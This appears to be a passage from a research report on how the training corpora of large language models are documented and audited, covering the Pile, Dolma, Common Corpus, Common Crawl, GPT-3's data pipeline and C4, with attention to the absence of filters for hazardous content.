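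- *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) warns that its mixture of Wikipedia and BookCorpus differs from BERT's real training data.

The original was still somewhat accessible in these years. The copy on Hugging Face has 74,004,228 sentences, the same number Zhu and colleagues reported in 2015.

BookCorpusOpen is the best known of the replacements. The Pile, a large open training corpus, includes it under the name BookCorpus2. BookCorpusOpen has 17,868 books, about two and a half times the number of distinct titles in the original. It is a new collection from the same site, made at least five years later, and Bandy and Vincent expect it to have similar problems with copyright and skewed sampling.

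Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BookCorpusOpen* now marks the dataset as defunct because the source data is unavailable. It lists the licence as "unknown", and most of its sections contain only placeholder text. The card links to Bandy and Vincent's paper as a "data sheet for this dataset", but they used BookCorpusOpen mainly for comparison, and their counts of duplicates, empty files and licence statements all come from the 2015 corpus.

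## Corpora documented by their makers: the Pile and its successors

Bandy and Vincent had to guess at decisions that the makers of BookCorpus could easily have explained, but the makers of the Pile explained theirs. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released the Pile on 1 January 2021 for training large language models. A year later, *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) answered a version of the datasheet questions, often separately for each of the corpus's 22 sources. These include part of Common Crawl, biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. The corpus contains 211,043,181 documents and 825.18 GiB of text.

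### Precise and vague answers

The Pile's documentation is most precise about sources that somebody else had already catalogued. The Pile includes every article that was in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, in June 2020, and all of one dated version of English Wikipedia. For research preprints, its makers name the last file they downloaded. A reader can check whether the Pile includes a particular biomedical paper by looking up when PubMed Central added it.

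The answer for the web pages is much less useful. Biderman and colleagues write that they included a tiny fraction of Common Crawl, "chosen arbitrarily and heavily filtered", and refer readers to the paper that introduced the corpus. In that paper, *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) report that they divided the crawl files from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks and processed 22 chosen at random, or 0.6 percent. They trained a classifier to recognise pages like those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and kept about 24 percent of the documents. Neither account identifies which pages were included.

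Some answers look unfinished. The entries for philosophy papers and for comments on the technology site Hacker News still have "[date]" in place of the cut-off. Elsewhere in the datasheet, the makers give the Hacker News date as 20 September 2020, but they state in another answer that all data collection ended by 1 September. In the entry for grant abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health, they report scraping the philosophy papers, probably because they copied the text from the entry above. Google's researchers saw errors spread in the same way when their colleagues wrote Data Cards.

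By the datasheet's figures, Common Crawl makes up 27.5 percent of the Pile's text. It makes up only 18.1 percent of what a model sees in one pass through the corpus, because the makers repeated sources they considered better, such as Wikipedia, which appears three times. Only the paper lists sizes that include these repeats.

The answers on content are the vaguest. Asked whether any of the text could offend people or make them anxious, the Pile's makers answer "probably" for 20 of the 22 sources and "probably not" for computer code and generated maths problems. That is likely true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between court opinions and film subtitles, which get the same answer. The makers answer "Not applicable" when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the data, although the corpus contains 517,401 Enron emails.

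Asked about export restrictions, the makers answer that there are no fees, access restrictions or *import* restrictions. "Import" may be a slip, but they also don't describe any check for controlled technical information.

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are uncertain, writing that at this scale it is "impractical to systematically search through every text" to confirm that each one is what it purports to be. The impractical part was judging what the documents were, since software can go through every text. Gao and colleagues, for example, counted every run of 13 consecutive words or symbols in the Common Crawl part and found about 40 billion different ones.

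### Measuring topics, profanity and bias

Gao and colleagues wrote that nobody who had made a dataset for very large language models had seriously documented it. They used several automatic methods to describe the Pile's contents.

The Pile's makers identified topics in each source using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur in the same documents. They set the number of groups to 16 per source and ran the method on the English text in a random 0.1 percent of the corpus that they had set aside for testing. They then measured how well the topics from the Common Crawl part predicted the words in the other sources. The fit was especially poor for computer code, philosophy papers and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Programming, logic, physics and law seemed to be largely missing from the Common Crawl topics.

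A 16-topic model is a good way to find out that a corpus of web pages needs more physics, but it can't find a rare subject. With 55 million pages, the average topic covers 3.4 million, so a few hundred pages on something unusual would be absorbed into one of them.

To measure profanity, the team first tried a public list of rude words, sorted into sexual terms, slurs, both and neither. They abandoned it because people misspell such words on purpose, the words keep changing, and the right category depends on context. They then used a ready-made classifier and calculated the share of words and of sentences that it flagged in each source. They ran it only on English, since it also flags the German word "die", which means "the". Most sources were less profane than the Common Crawl part.

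The Pile's makers measured bias by counting which words appear in the same sentence. For each adjective and adverb, they took the difference between how often it occurs with "he" and with "she", and multiplied it by the square root of the word's frequency so that rare words would not dominate. "Military" and "criminal" were associated more with men, and "little" and "married" more with women. They made similar counts for religions and for phrases such as "black man", and scored how positive or negative the surrounding words were. The average score was negative for every racial group, which they suspect is because such phrases often occur in news reports about crime suspects.

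All of these methods find either common content or content the researchers had decided to look for. The count of 13-word runs mostly turned up decorative rows of dashes, broken web code and advertising boilerplate, because the researchers examined only the 1,000 most frequent runs, each of which occurs at least 20,000 times. Obscure content is in the rare runs, which they did not examine. They also did not look for text that could help someone cause serious harm.

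The Pile's makers left some material out and explained why. For example, they rejected the historical record of debates in the US Congress because it contained a lot of extremely racist speech. They generally prefer to document troubling text and keep it. They argue that a person can read something racist without adopting its views, and that models should learn to do the same. They admit that models could not yet do this, so they excluded some text.

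Their argument works better for opinions than for dangerous knowledge. Someone who reads instructions for causing harm and disapproves of them still knows the instructions. A model that has learned them also retains them, even if its developers later train it to refuse to repeat them.

### Dolma and the later OLMo corpora

The Allen Institute for AI built Dolma to train its first OLMo models. The corpus is about thirteen times the size of the Pile and has 4.4 billion documents and 3 trillion tokens, with 81 percent of the tokens from Common Crawl. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) include a full datasheet as an appendix to *Dolma*. They also published the software that made the corpus and, for most of the filters, the share of text each removed.

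Perhaps Dolma's most useful addition is that users can trace individual documents. EleutherAI removed metadata from the Pile's sources, and Gao and colleagues could not determine which individual texts were copyrighted, so users who want to avoid such texts have to drop whole sources. Dolma keeps the address of each web page, the repository name for each code file, and an identifier for each academic paper. A user can find or delete a single page, or retrieve the original from Common Crawl.

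Publishing the software helps when the written answers conflict. One answer in the datasheet describes removing individual sentences that a classifier scored as toxic, but a later answer describes removing whole documents that contained them. For the same cut-off score, the datasheet gives the share removed as 1.01 percent of the data, while the main paper gives it as 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the content. The developers may have counted different things, which a reader can check in the code. Other conflicts are harder to resolve this way. In one answer, the developers say that they restrict access and prohibit discriminatory uses, but the paper announces an open licence that requires only attribution.

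Soldaini and colleagues built Dolma's toxicity filter from forum comments that people had labelled with terms such as insulting, threatening or obscene. A dangerous document in calm technical prose would probably not score highly. The developers also tested a much stricter cut-off, which removed about a third of the text and generally produced better models. They chose the looser one because they needed enough tokens, so the amount of toxic text in Dolma depends partly on its target size.

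None of the datasheet's answers mentions hazardous knowledge. One question is about whether the dataset could expose the people in it to harm, and the developers respond by discussing personal and financial information. On export restrictions, they tell users to check the release page. They report that the three websites contributing the most tokens are a patent database and two scientific publishers. This suggests that the corpus has plenty of technical writing, but it doesn't show which subjects that writing covers.

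Dolma's developers list as a limitation that the corpus can't be fully inspected. They write that they therefore can't fully describe the harms that including or excluding particular content might cause.

For OLMo 2, the institute relied more on other people's corpora. *OLMo-Detect* traces the seven components of the training mix to three earlier collections. The web component is the top 10 percent of another group's corpus, as ranked by a quality classifier. The research papers in LaTeX came from a version of Dolma, which had taken them from the RedPajama dataset. Finding out what is in the mix therefore requires reading several sets of documentation.

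The institute now publishes nearly everything for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* announces the release of the training mix, the 9-trillion-token pool from which the developers drew it, the software for each step, and intermediate model checkpoints. Comparing the pool with the mix shows which cleaned documents the sampling left out or repeated. The release also includes a 150-billion-token sample for people who lack the computing power to handle the larger datasets.

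*Olmix* (2026), a study of how to choose mixture proportions, divides the web corpus from OLMo 2 into 24 topics and gives the number of tokens in each. This is more detailed than 16 topics for each source, and the labels cover the whole corpus. But 24 topics are still very broad for trillions of tokens, and a dangerous page would get the same label as harmless pages on its subject.

### Common Corpus and other open collections

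Some makers of newer corpora select text by its copyright status. Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, has 2 trillion tokens in 517 million documents, all either out of copyright or under licences that allow reuse. Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues gathered them from government records, libraries, open-access journals, code repositories and a few websites (*Common Corpus*, 2025). About 57 percent of the tokens are in the public domain. Every document is labelled with its licence and language, so a user can select, for example, only French texts in the public domain. The great majority of documents also have a source address.

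A licence shows who may copy a text and has no bearing on whether the text is dangerous. A hazardous scientific paper may well have a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

Langlais and colleagues also looked for harmful language, mainly because old books and newspapers are full of prejudice. They trained a classifier to detect five kinds of harm: bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence and abuse. The last category is the closest to hazardous content, but the classifier was meant to catch offensive passages in historical texts, not usable instructions for causing harm.

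Their cleaning makes the corpus harder to check against its sources. They sometimes used a model to rewrite a harmful document without the offensive parts. Another model corrects scanning errors and can rewrite badly damaged pages. They also replaced personal details with realistic invented ones, so a reader who finds a phone number can't tell whether it is real and the filter missed it. They estimate that the standard tool identified 55 to 60 percent of the texts with phone numbers, and their improved version 85 percent. Makers seldom give such figures, which are much more informative than a statement that they removed personal information.

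Common Pile is a similar collection of about a trillion English tokens. It includes web pages under Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse a work on certain conditions. Langlais and colleagues point out that finding these pages automatically is unreliable, since a licence notice on a blog may apply only to one of its photographs.

FineWeb, Hugging Face's corpus of web pages, records each page's address, Common Crawl snapshot and crawl date. *Olmo 3* lists Apertus, a Swiss model, as one of the few other models with published training data. Its developers left out pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the sites opted out. They also filtered out toxic and personal content.

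| Corpus | Published with the text | Information on each document | Content the makers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Processing code, datasheet | Which of the 22 sources it came from | Profanity; bias about gender, religion and race |
| Dolma | Processing software, datasheet, removal rates | Web address or other identifier | Hateful and obscene language; personal details |
| Common Corpus | Cleaning tools, account of sources | Licence, language, usually a web address | Five kinds of harmful language; personal details |

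The documentation for these three corpora doesn't describe any label or filter for hazardous subject matter, so a developer who wanted to remove that material would have to build one.

### Releasing the data in place of describing it

The Olmo developers argue that anyone releasing a leading model should make the whole process behind it accessible, including all the data. On this view, the best documentation of a corpus is the corpus itself in searchable form, and the datasheet is a guide to it.

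Soldaini and colleagues searched Dolma for the questions in well-known tests of language models, because a model trained on the questions will get an inflated score. They found six complete test sets. Many of the copies were in the code portion, since programmers often keep test sets in their public repositories. Readers could not have learned this from a datasheet that described the source only as computer code. The search worked because the researchers had the exact text, and an unfamiliar document on a dangerous subject would be harder to find.

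Outsiders can also find serious problems that the makers missed. Researchers showed that LAION, a large open dataset of images with captions, contained images of child sexual abuse. Its makers took it down in 2023 and released a cleaned version the next year. If they had kept LAION private, other researchers would probably not have found the images, but releasing it also gave everyone who downloaded it a way to reach the images.

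Books3, which makes up about 12 percent of the Pile, shows the legal risk. Shawn Presser took its 196,640 books from a copy of a private file-sharing site. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that Books3 consists almost entirely of copyrighted works and that some details of how it was made were never public. They argue that, as far as they know, US law allows this use because they had heavily processed the text for research. Gao and colleagues add that the site hosting the books did not have the owners' permission to post them.

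In 2023, authors sued companies including Meta and Microsoft over their use of Books3, and the original dataset went offline. Langlais and colleagues list two other removals over copyright or the threat of a dispute: a Dutch language model whose training data had drawn complaints, and a popular set of maths test problems. They note that developers of open datasets are often independent or work in small organisations, for whom losing a dataset is expensive. Legal pressure falls most heavily on the most open developers, because companies that have never published their training data have nothing for rights holders to take down.

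Removing Books3 also undoes some of the benefit of releasing the data. The Pile's datasheet still lists the 196,640 books, but a researcher who wants to check that figure now has to find an unofficial copy. Models trained on Books3 and copies that people had already downloaded still exist.

Developers have responded to the court cases by choosing safer sources. Soldaini and colleagues, for example, left Books3 out of Dolma and used old public-domain books instead. They acknowledge that many models train on text that nobody can legally redistribute, so an open corpus can't fully represent what those models learn from. If a search of Dolma finds nothing on a subject, that is therefore only weak evidence that a closed model wasn't trained on it.

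Releasing a corpus also means redistributing any hazardous text in it. When discussing confidential material, Biderman and colleagues make the usual defence that everything in the Pile was already public. This is reasonable for a page that anyone can still visit, but less so for one its author has since deleted. Dolma's developers offer a form for people who want their details removed, but this doesn't remove them from copies that others have already downloaded.

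A label for hazardous content would be the most useful thing to add, and also the riskiest to publish. Developers could easily remove the flagged pages, but people with bad intentions could use the labels to find them. Soldaini and colleagues published a list of the 26,123 banned or adult Reddit forums they excluded, which probably does little harm. A similar list of pages about weapons would be more dangerous.

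The makers could instead publish only the number of flagged documents and how they found them, and share the labels with researchers they have vetted. Dolma's developers already share their raw data only on request, for reasons unrelated to safety. If hazard labels were shared this way, most readers would have to rely on the makers' count, or on the word of the few people allowed to check it.

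## Common Crawl and the datasets derived from it

The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb and most other open web corpora start from Common Crawl. Their creators filtered it in different ways, but as Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. To find out what such a corpus could contain, a reader has to start with the archive and trace every change made to it before training.

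### How the crawler chooses pages

Much of the public information about these choices comes from *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). In mid-2023 Stefan Baack, then a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each. He also went through 376 threads on Common Crawl's mailing list, searched older threads back to 2011, and read its website, the engineer's slides and published interviews with its founder.

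Common Crawl's founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google in 2007 because he worried that its data would give it a monopoly on innovation. He wanted small companies and researchers to have the kind of crawl that only search engines had. For years the crawler depended on lists of web addresses that other companies donated. Since 2017 it has chosen sites almost entirely by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to every other site through links. In the usual definition, every other site adds 1/n to a site's score, where n is the fewest links needed to reach the site from there. If 100 sites link to a site directly and another 1,000 are two links away, it scores 100 plus 500, or 600. Unlike Google's PageRank, harmonic centrality gives no extra weight to links from important sites.

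The score applies to the whole site. A site with a higher score is more likely to be in a crawl, and the crawler fetches more of its pages. The crawler then raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while, and stops at a monthly quota. The director told Baack that three billion pages gave a good sample, and that ten times as many would bring in more junk from lower-ranked pages.

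Common Crawl (2025) put the number of pages it could choose from at more than a trillion, so a monthly crawl covers about 0.2 or 0.3 percent of them. It doesn't normally copy whole sites either, and even Wikipedia is only partly included. By Common Crawl's figures, the August 2026 snapshot has pages from 33.1 million registered domains, an average of 65 pages each.

Obscure content is less likely to be in the archive, because a specialist site that few others link to will have a low score. The score does not depend on subject matter, so hazardous text is more likely to be archived if it is on a large scientific site than on an isolated personal page. Baack also found that most of the archive is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version.

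### What Common Crawl stores and what it leaves alone

Each snapshot contains the raw pages, extracted plain text, metadata and an index of URLs. Common Crawl also publishes the robots.txt files that the crawler read and the responses to failed requests, so a researcher can often distinguish a page that the crawler couldn't fetch from one that it never tried to fetch. Images and PDFs are rare, so most scientific papers in PDF form reach training corpora by another route, such as the Olmo developers' separate crawl.

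Some pages are incomplete because the crawler cuts off long ones. The limit was 1 mebibyte until March 2025, when it rose to 5 mebibytes. A very long page from an older snapshot may therefore stop partway through, as will every copy of it in a derivative dataset.

Common Crawl deliberately does not remove hate speech or other offensive material. Its director told Baack that such pages "might be of value to downstream users", such as researchers measuring how common hate speech is in a country. He thought that anyone wanting to change a language model's behaviour should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Spam is the main exception, because networks of linked advertising pages can trap the crawler. Staff watch for these networks and intervene by hand.

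None of this is a check for dangerous knowledge. A reader who learns that a corpus comes from Common Crawl can therefore conclude that nobody removed pages for being hazardous before the corpus's makers started work.

Common Crawl has changed slightly since Baack's interviews. According to its *October/November 2025 Newsletter* (2025), it now supplies quality and topic labels from IBM's GneissWeb project, which let users pick out pages on subjects such as medicine and technology. Adding the labels does not remove any pages.

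### Removal requests and the public index

Site owners can keep the crawler out with robots.txt, and Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the two lines they need. The block affects only future crawls. In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing an opt-out registry to alert the many users of its data who didn't know that site owners had sent it legal requests. The registry lists those owners' sites.

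Two months later *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, which PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes. Many news sites send a reader's browser the full article and then run code to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the whole article. Reisner found millions of articles from publications that normally charge for them.

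Reisner also found articles that publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove. Common Crawl had told some publishers that removal was 50, 70 or 80 percent complete, but the file dates showed no sign that any archived content file had been altered since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. Reisner found similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains.

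In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta (2025), rejected the accusation of lying to publishers and wrote that the crawler doesn't log in to sites or go behind paywalls. He said staff can't remove content from the archive files without breaking the files' integrity, so they leave the affected addresses out of later crawls and hide them in the public tools and indexes.

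Reisner and Skrenta agree on most of the facts. An article that a website sends to every visitor and then covers with a paywall can be described as either publicly accessible or paywalled. Both also describe old files that stay the same while the search results change.

A match in the Common Crawl index is good evidence that the crawler fetched a page. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that it did not, at least for sites that have asked for removal, and only the archive files can settle the question. If someone asked Common Crawl to withdraw a dangerous page, the page would presumably be hidden from casual searchers but remain in the bulk files that developers use to build corpora.

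The dispute has continued in 2026. Bloomberg reported in *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) that 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, had opted out. Their trade association, the News Media Alliance, complained in its *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026) that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. It added that the registry is one of 27 items at the foot of Common Crawl's home page and carries no instruction to avoid the listed sites. In a June letter, a second trade body demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' articles and delete those it had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Skrenta declined to comment on that letter. In an update to users the same month, *Common Crawl Foundation* (Skrenta, 2026), he wrote that work on the registry was continuing.

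The registry is useful documentation, but it is separate from the data. A developer who downloaded a filtered copy of the archive years ago has no particular reason to check the registry.

### What Baack found about filtering

Since Common Crawl leaves selection to its users, Baack also examined how language model builders describe their filters. He found four common kinds: keeping one language, removing pages by keyword or simple rule, keeping pages that a classifier scores as similar to a trusted collection, and removing duplicates. The keyword filters and simple rules mostly targeted pornography and leftover menu text. Classifiers often used Reddit votes as a measure of quality, although Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and some of its communities are toxic.

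Builders also tended to reuse a few popular filtered versions of Common Crawl, partly so that they could compare models fairly. BigScience, a large international research project, included Common Crawl text because leaving it out would have made its model hard to compare with earlier ones. The makers of the popular versions usually made them to train a model, and afterwards had little reason to update the filters in response to criticism.

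Baack concludes that builders show little reflection about the limits of the archive. He bases this on what they published and did not interview them. That is good evidence of what the documentation leaves out but weaker evidence of what the builders considered, since a team could have argued at length about hazardous pages without mentioning it in its paper.

Dataset builders have since put much more work into filtering, but mainly to improve models' test scores. Their screening for unwanted subjects is still simple. For *Olmo 3*, the developers removed pages whose web addresses contained words from lists compiled for FineWeb and an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. That step cut about 1 percent of the documents. It would miss a page with dangerous text and an ordinary address.

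### From Common Crawl to GPT-3

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT, shows how much information a chain of processing steps can lose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, describes the starting point as 41 shards of monthly Common Crawl data from 2016 to 2019 but doesn't name the snapshots.

For GPT-3, OpenAI started from 45 terabytes of compressed plain text. Gao and colleagues list GPT-3 among the projects that used Common Crawl's own extracted text, which often includes menus and page footers. They argue that filtering out whole documents can't solve this, because the menus and footers are inside documents that are otherwise worth keeping.

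According to the summary in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), OpenAI next filtered the text with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, then removed near-duplicates. WebText was GPT-2's training text, gathered from links in Reddit posts with at least three points. The remaining text came to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. That is only about 1.4 bytes per token, so this figure must also be for compressed text, and OpenAI kept about 1.3 percent of what it started with.

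OpenAI then mixed the filtered pages with four other collections. Common Crawl had a weight of 60 percent in a training run of 300 billion tokens, so it supplied 180 billion tokens from a filtered set of 410 billion. A page that survived every filter therefore had about a 44 percent chance of being used in training.

The share of GPT-3's data that came from Common Crawl depends on whether one counts the text OpenAI had available or the text the model was trained on. Baack writes that more than 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, which is right for the available text (410 billion of 499 billion tokens). The *New York Times* used 60 percent in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which is right for the text used in training.

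Outsiders have the years, sizes, weights and a description of the method, but not the page addresses, crawl dates, snapshot names or a list of what the filters removed. OpenAI may well have kept such records internally. It reports in its paper that a bug left some test questions in the training text and that retraining would have cost too much. Someone who read only the plan for removing these overlaps would have believed they were gone.

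### From DCLM to the OLMo models

DCLM-baseline, a 2024 corpus of 3.6 trillion tokens, is part of a more openly documented chain. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes how the DCLM team removed duplicates, applied simple rules, scored the remaining pages with a small classifier and kept the top 10 percent. The Allen Institute for AI then used the result as the web component of OLMo 2's training data. The table shows what a reader can recover at each step.

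| Step | Information that is still available | Information that is lost or hard to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshot | Address, fetch time, language, snapshot, position in the archive | Addresses that the crawler knew about and skipped |
| Extracted text | The words, and any page details the builder copies across | Layout, images, links, the end of very long pages |
| DCLM-baseline | Text, address, quality score, description of the method | The reason each missing page is missing |
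| OLMo 2 training mix | The text, and the collection that each component came from | Earlier history, unless the reader goes back to each collection's own documents |
| Report on the model | Names of components, token totals | Individual pages, which a reader has to look up in the data |

The quality score is hard to interpret because it depends on the data used to train the classifier. The classifier's examples of good pages came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. OpenHermes is itself derived from other datasets, and *Tracing the Roots* (2026), a study of dataset origins, uses it as an example and traces its ancestry back three levels. To understand fully why a web page is in DCLM-baseline, and so in OLMo 2, a reader would have to trace the sources of OpenHermes, even though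 it contributed no text to the corpus.

For Olmo 3, the institute's developers went back to Common Crawl and largely repeated the DCLM steps themselves. This recovers some information, as they name the first and last of their 104 snapshots, CC-MAIN-2013-20 and CC-MAIN-2024-51.

But the developers also inherited other people's decisions through word lists, and readers have to turn to the makers of FineWeb and RefinedWeb for the reasons behind them. Their description of text extraction is also confusing. They write that they processed Common Crawl's WET files with Resiliparse, a tool for extracting text from raw pages, but WET files already contain plain text. They may have meant the raw files. The published code could settle this, but there is no code to check for GPT-3.

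### How documentation gets lost

In both chains, each maker mainly describes its own work, as McMillan-Major and Bender advise for data statements. If one maker documents nothing, users of the later datasets lack that information. Earlier documents can also be hard to find. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that information about the origins of datasets for later training stages is usually scattered across papers, Hugging Face pages and blogs, and rarely has a standard form.

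*IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, is unusually open about such gaps. Its corpus has about 100 billion tokens, of which about 25 billion are filtered web text. The paper lists the web text's original volume, cutoff date, classifier thresholds and deduplication details as unavailable. Another 60 billion tokens come from general corpora whose names and versions are also missing. The appendix accounts for the full total, but readers can't trace about 85 percent of the text to any particular source.

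A second problem is that a name can stay the same while the data changes. "Common Crawl" covers snapshots from before and after the crawler changed how it chooses sites in 2017 and its size limit in 2025. Snapshots have also shrunk recently, from 2.61 billion pages on 47 million hosts in October 2025 (Common Crawl, *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025) to 2.14 billion pages on 40.2 million hosts in August 2026. A summary that names only "Common Crawl" could refer to any of these snapshots.

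The names of derivative datasets can also be too imprecise to identify their contents. Hugging Face keeps adding to FineWeb, so published sizes range from 15 trillion to more than 18.5 trillion tokens. C4 is fixed, since it comes from the single snapshot of April 2019, but it has more than one version. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes three: one with all the filters, one without the blocklist, and one with hardly any filtering. If a model report mentions C4 without saying which version, readers can't tell whether the blocklist was applied, and that filter would matter most for sensitive subjects.

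Filters can also combine in ways that nobody has measured. Suppose that five filters each keep 90 percent of ordinary pages but only 80 percent of pages on a specialist subject, perhaps because those pages are short or full of symbols. If the filters act independently, together they keep 59 percent of the ordinary pages and 33 percent of the specialist ones. Even if the dataset's makers accurately reported that each filter removed about 10 percent of pages, readers could not tell that the subject had lost two thirds of its pages. A hazardous subject that people write about in long, tidy documents could instead lose a smaller share of its pages than ordinary subjects do.

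The FineWeb team added one stage at a time and trained a model after each change to see whether it helped. This measures the joint effect on test scores, but not what happened to any particular subject. The Olmo 3 paper notes that the order of its simple rules makes no difference to the final result, because each rule is applied to a page independently of the others. The order does change the removal rate of each rule, since a page that several rules would remove is counted only under the first.

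The cut-off for a top 10 percent selection depends on the other pages in the pool, so looser rules beforehand would change which pages qualify, even with the same classifier. The published figure of 10 percent also doesn't show how well any one subject is represented, since it could make up a large part of the selected pages or be almost missing from them.

### Keeping page details through the chain

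The most direct remedy is for every dataset maker to copy a few details about each page into the next dataset. The archive's index already holds such details, and three of its fields together locate the stored page, according to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*. With them, anyone holding a filtered document could go back to the original, see what the extraction left out, and find the snapshot it came from.

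This would take little storage. For the August 2026 snapshot, one version of the full index takes up 0.20 tebibytes, about 3.4 percent of the size of the extracted text (5.84 tebibytes). Dolma and FineWeb already keep some of this information.

It would still leave gaps:

- A dataset records only the pages that remain in it. To explain absences, the maker would also have to publish a log of rejected pages and the rule that rejected each one. In the Olmo 3 pipeline that log would be several times longer than the list of survivors.
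- Deduplication keeps one copy of a text. If an article appeared on 50 sites, the other 49 addresses vanish unless somebody stores them.
- Being in a dataset isn't the same as being used in training, as GPT-3's unused pages show.
- An address doesn't reveal the subject of a page, so details of this kind help people who already know which page they are looking for.

Some researchers try to reconstruct the missing history afterwards. *Tracing the Roots* and *OpenDataArena* describe systems in which AI models read papers and dataset pages, work out which dataset came from which, and draw a family tree. *Tracing the Roots* found 19 datasets containing test questions that had spread from one dataset to another. Both papers cover the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining. The same approach should work for web corpora, but it links whole datasets rather than pages, and it can only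 recover connections that somebody wrote down.

Baack suggested that Common Crawl could change its terms to require model builders to credit it, or even to disclose their filters. When Reisner asked Skrenta about this, Skrenta rejected the idea, calling Common Crawl "just a bunch of dusty bookshelves". He has a point about enforcement, since a small nonprofit would struggle to police the largest technology companies. But a requirement might have influenced the many builders who follow licence terms voluntarily.

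### Labelling every document

Dataset builders who can't learn a page's subject from its history can label the page directly. Essential AI did this for Essential-Web, which has 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. It labeled a set of pages with a fairly large open model, Qwen2.5-32B, then used those labels to train a much smaller model that could label the whole corpus. The small model ran on 512 GPUs for about a week, or about 90,000 GPU-hours, and processed roughly 73 documents per second on each GPU.

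Each document has labels in 12 categories. Three give its subject at increasing levels of detail, for example science, then mathematics, then algebra. Others cover the type of page, depth of reasoning, technical correctness and the reader's expected level of education. Two describe damage from crawling and text extraction, such as missing content, and so recover a little of the information that was not recorded in earlier steps.

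The labels are good enough to find documents on a broad subject. A search for mathematics returned 116 million documents, about 0.5 percent of the corpus. The researchers used an existing maths classifier to pick the best of these, then continued training a partly trained model on them. The model scored 22.4 percent on a test of school maths problems. A similar model scored 26.4 percent with FineMath, which was built with a special pipeline, and 4.8 percent with DCLM-baseline. *Essential-Web v1.0* estimates that building a subject-specific dataset previously took weeks or months.

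The labels are less dependable for rare content. Essential AI reports that the small model's agreement with other labellers is within 3 percent of the large model's, but this measures consistency rather than accuracy. If the subject label were wrong for one document in a thousand, 23.6 million documents would be mislabelled. For a subject with only a few thousand genuine pages, the pages wrongly given that label could easily outnumber them.

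There is also no category for hazardous content. As with the 24 topics for OLMo 2's web text, a dangerous page would share its label with a very large number of harmless ones. A developer could search one subject with far less computation than the whole corpus, but would miss any dangerous page that the model had labelled as another subject. Adding a hazard category would require retraining the labelling model and, for complete coverage, rerunning it on all 23.6 billion documents. Pages removed in earlier steps would still have no label.

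## Audits that checked a description against the data

In an audit, researchers check a corpus against somebody else's description of it, whereas Essential AI labelled a corpus it had built itself. Since 2021, audits have corrected the descriptions of several well-known corpora. The auditors mostly found problems that were common or that they already knew how to recognise.

### C4

Google researchers built C4 from one Common Crawl snapshot. They kept pages that a language detector rated at least 99 percent likely to be English and deleted lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation. They then dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, with placeholder text, or with any word on a public list of obscene words. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) documents these steps and describes the result as "reasonably clean and natural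 English text".

C4's creators published scripts for recreating the corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues put copies online and examined the text that remained and the text that a word list filter had removed.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" first counts the tokens in the C4 corpus by website. The largest source was Google's patent site, and a second patent site was in the top ten. US military sites supplied 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages, and British defence sites supplied another 1.2 million. Together these make up about 0.02 percent of the corpus, but nobody could have predicted that from the description of how it was built. The paper counts these pages by address and does not sort them by subject.

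Some of the patents in C4 were not natural English, because Google machine-translates foreign patents. More than 10 percent of the patents came from offices that require another language, though the translated share may be lower because some of those offices also accept English versions. Some older patents had been scanned into text before they were translated, so they contain errors from both steps.

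The researchers also searched C4 for questions and answers from standard tests of language models, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For the tests that ask a model to write text, between 2 and 25 percent of the expected answers were in C4. For one test built from Wikipedia, 54 percent of the sentences were in C4. The search would have missed reworded copies, so the real overlap is probably larger.

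The word list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, about 8 percent, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, about 21 percent. The removed pages were therefore about three times as long as the rest on average, which is plausible because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

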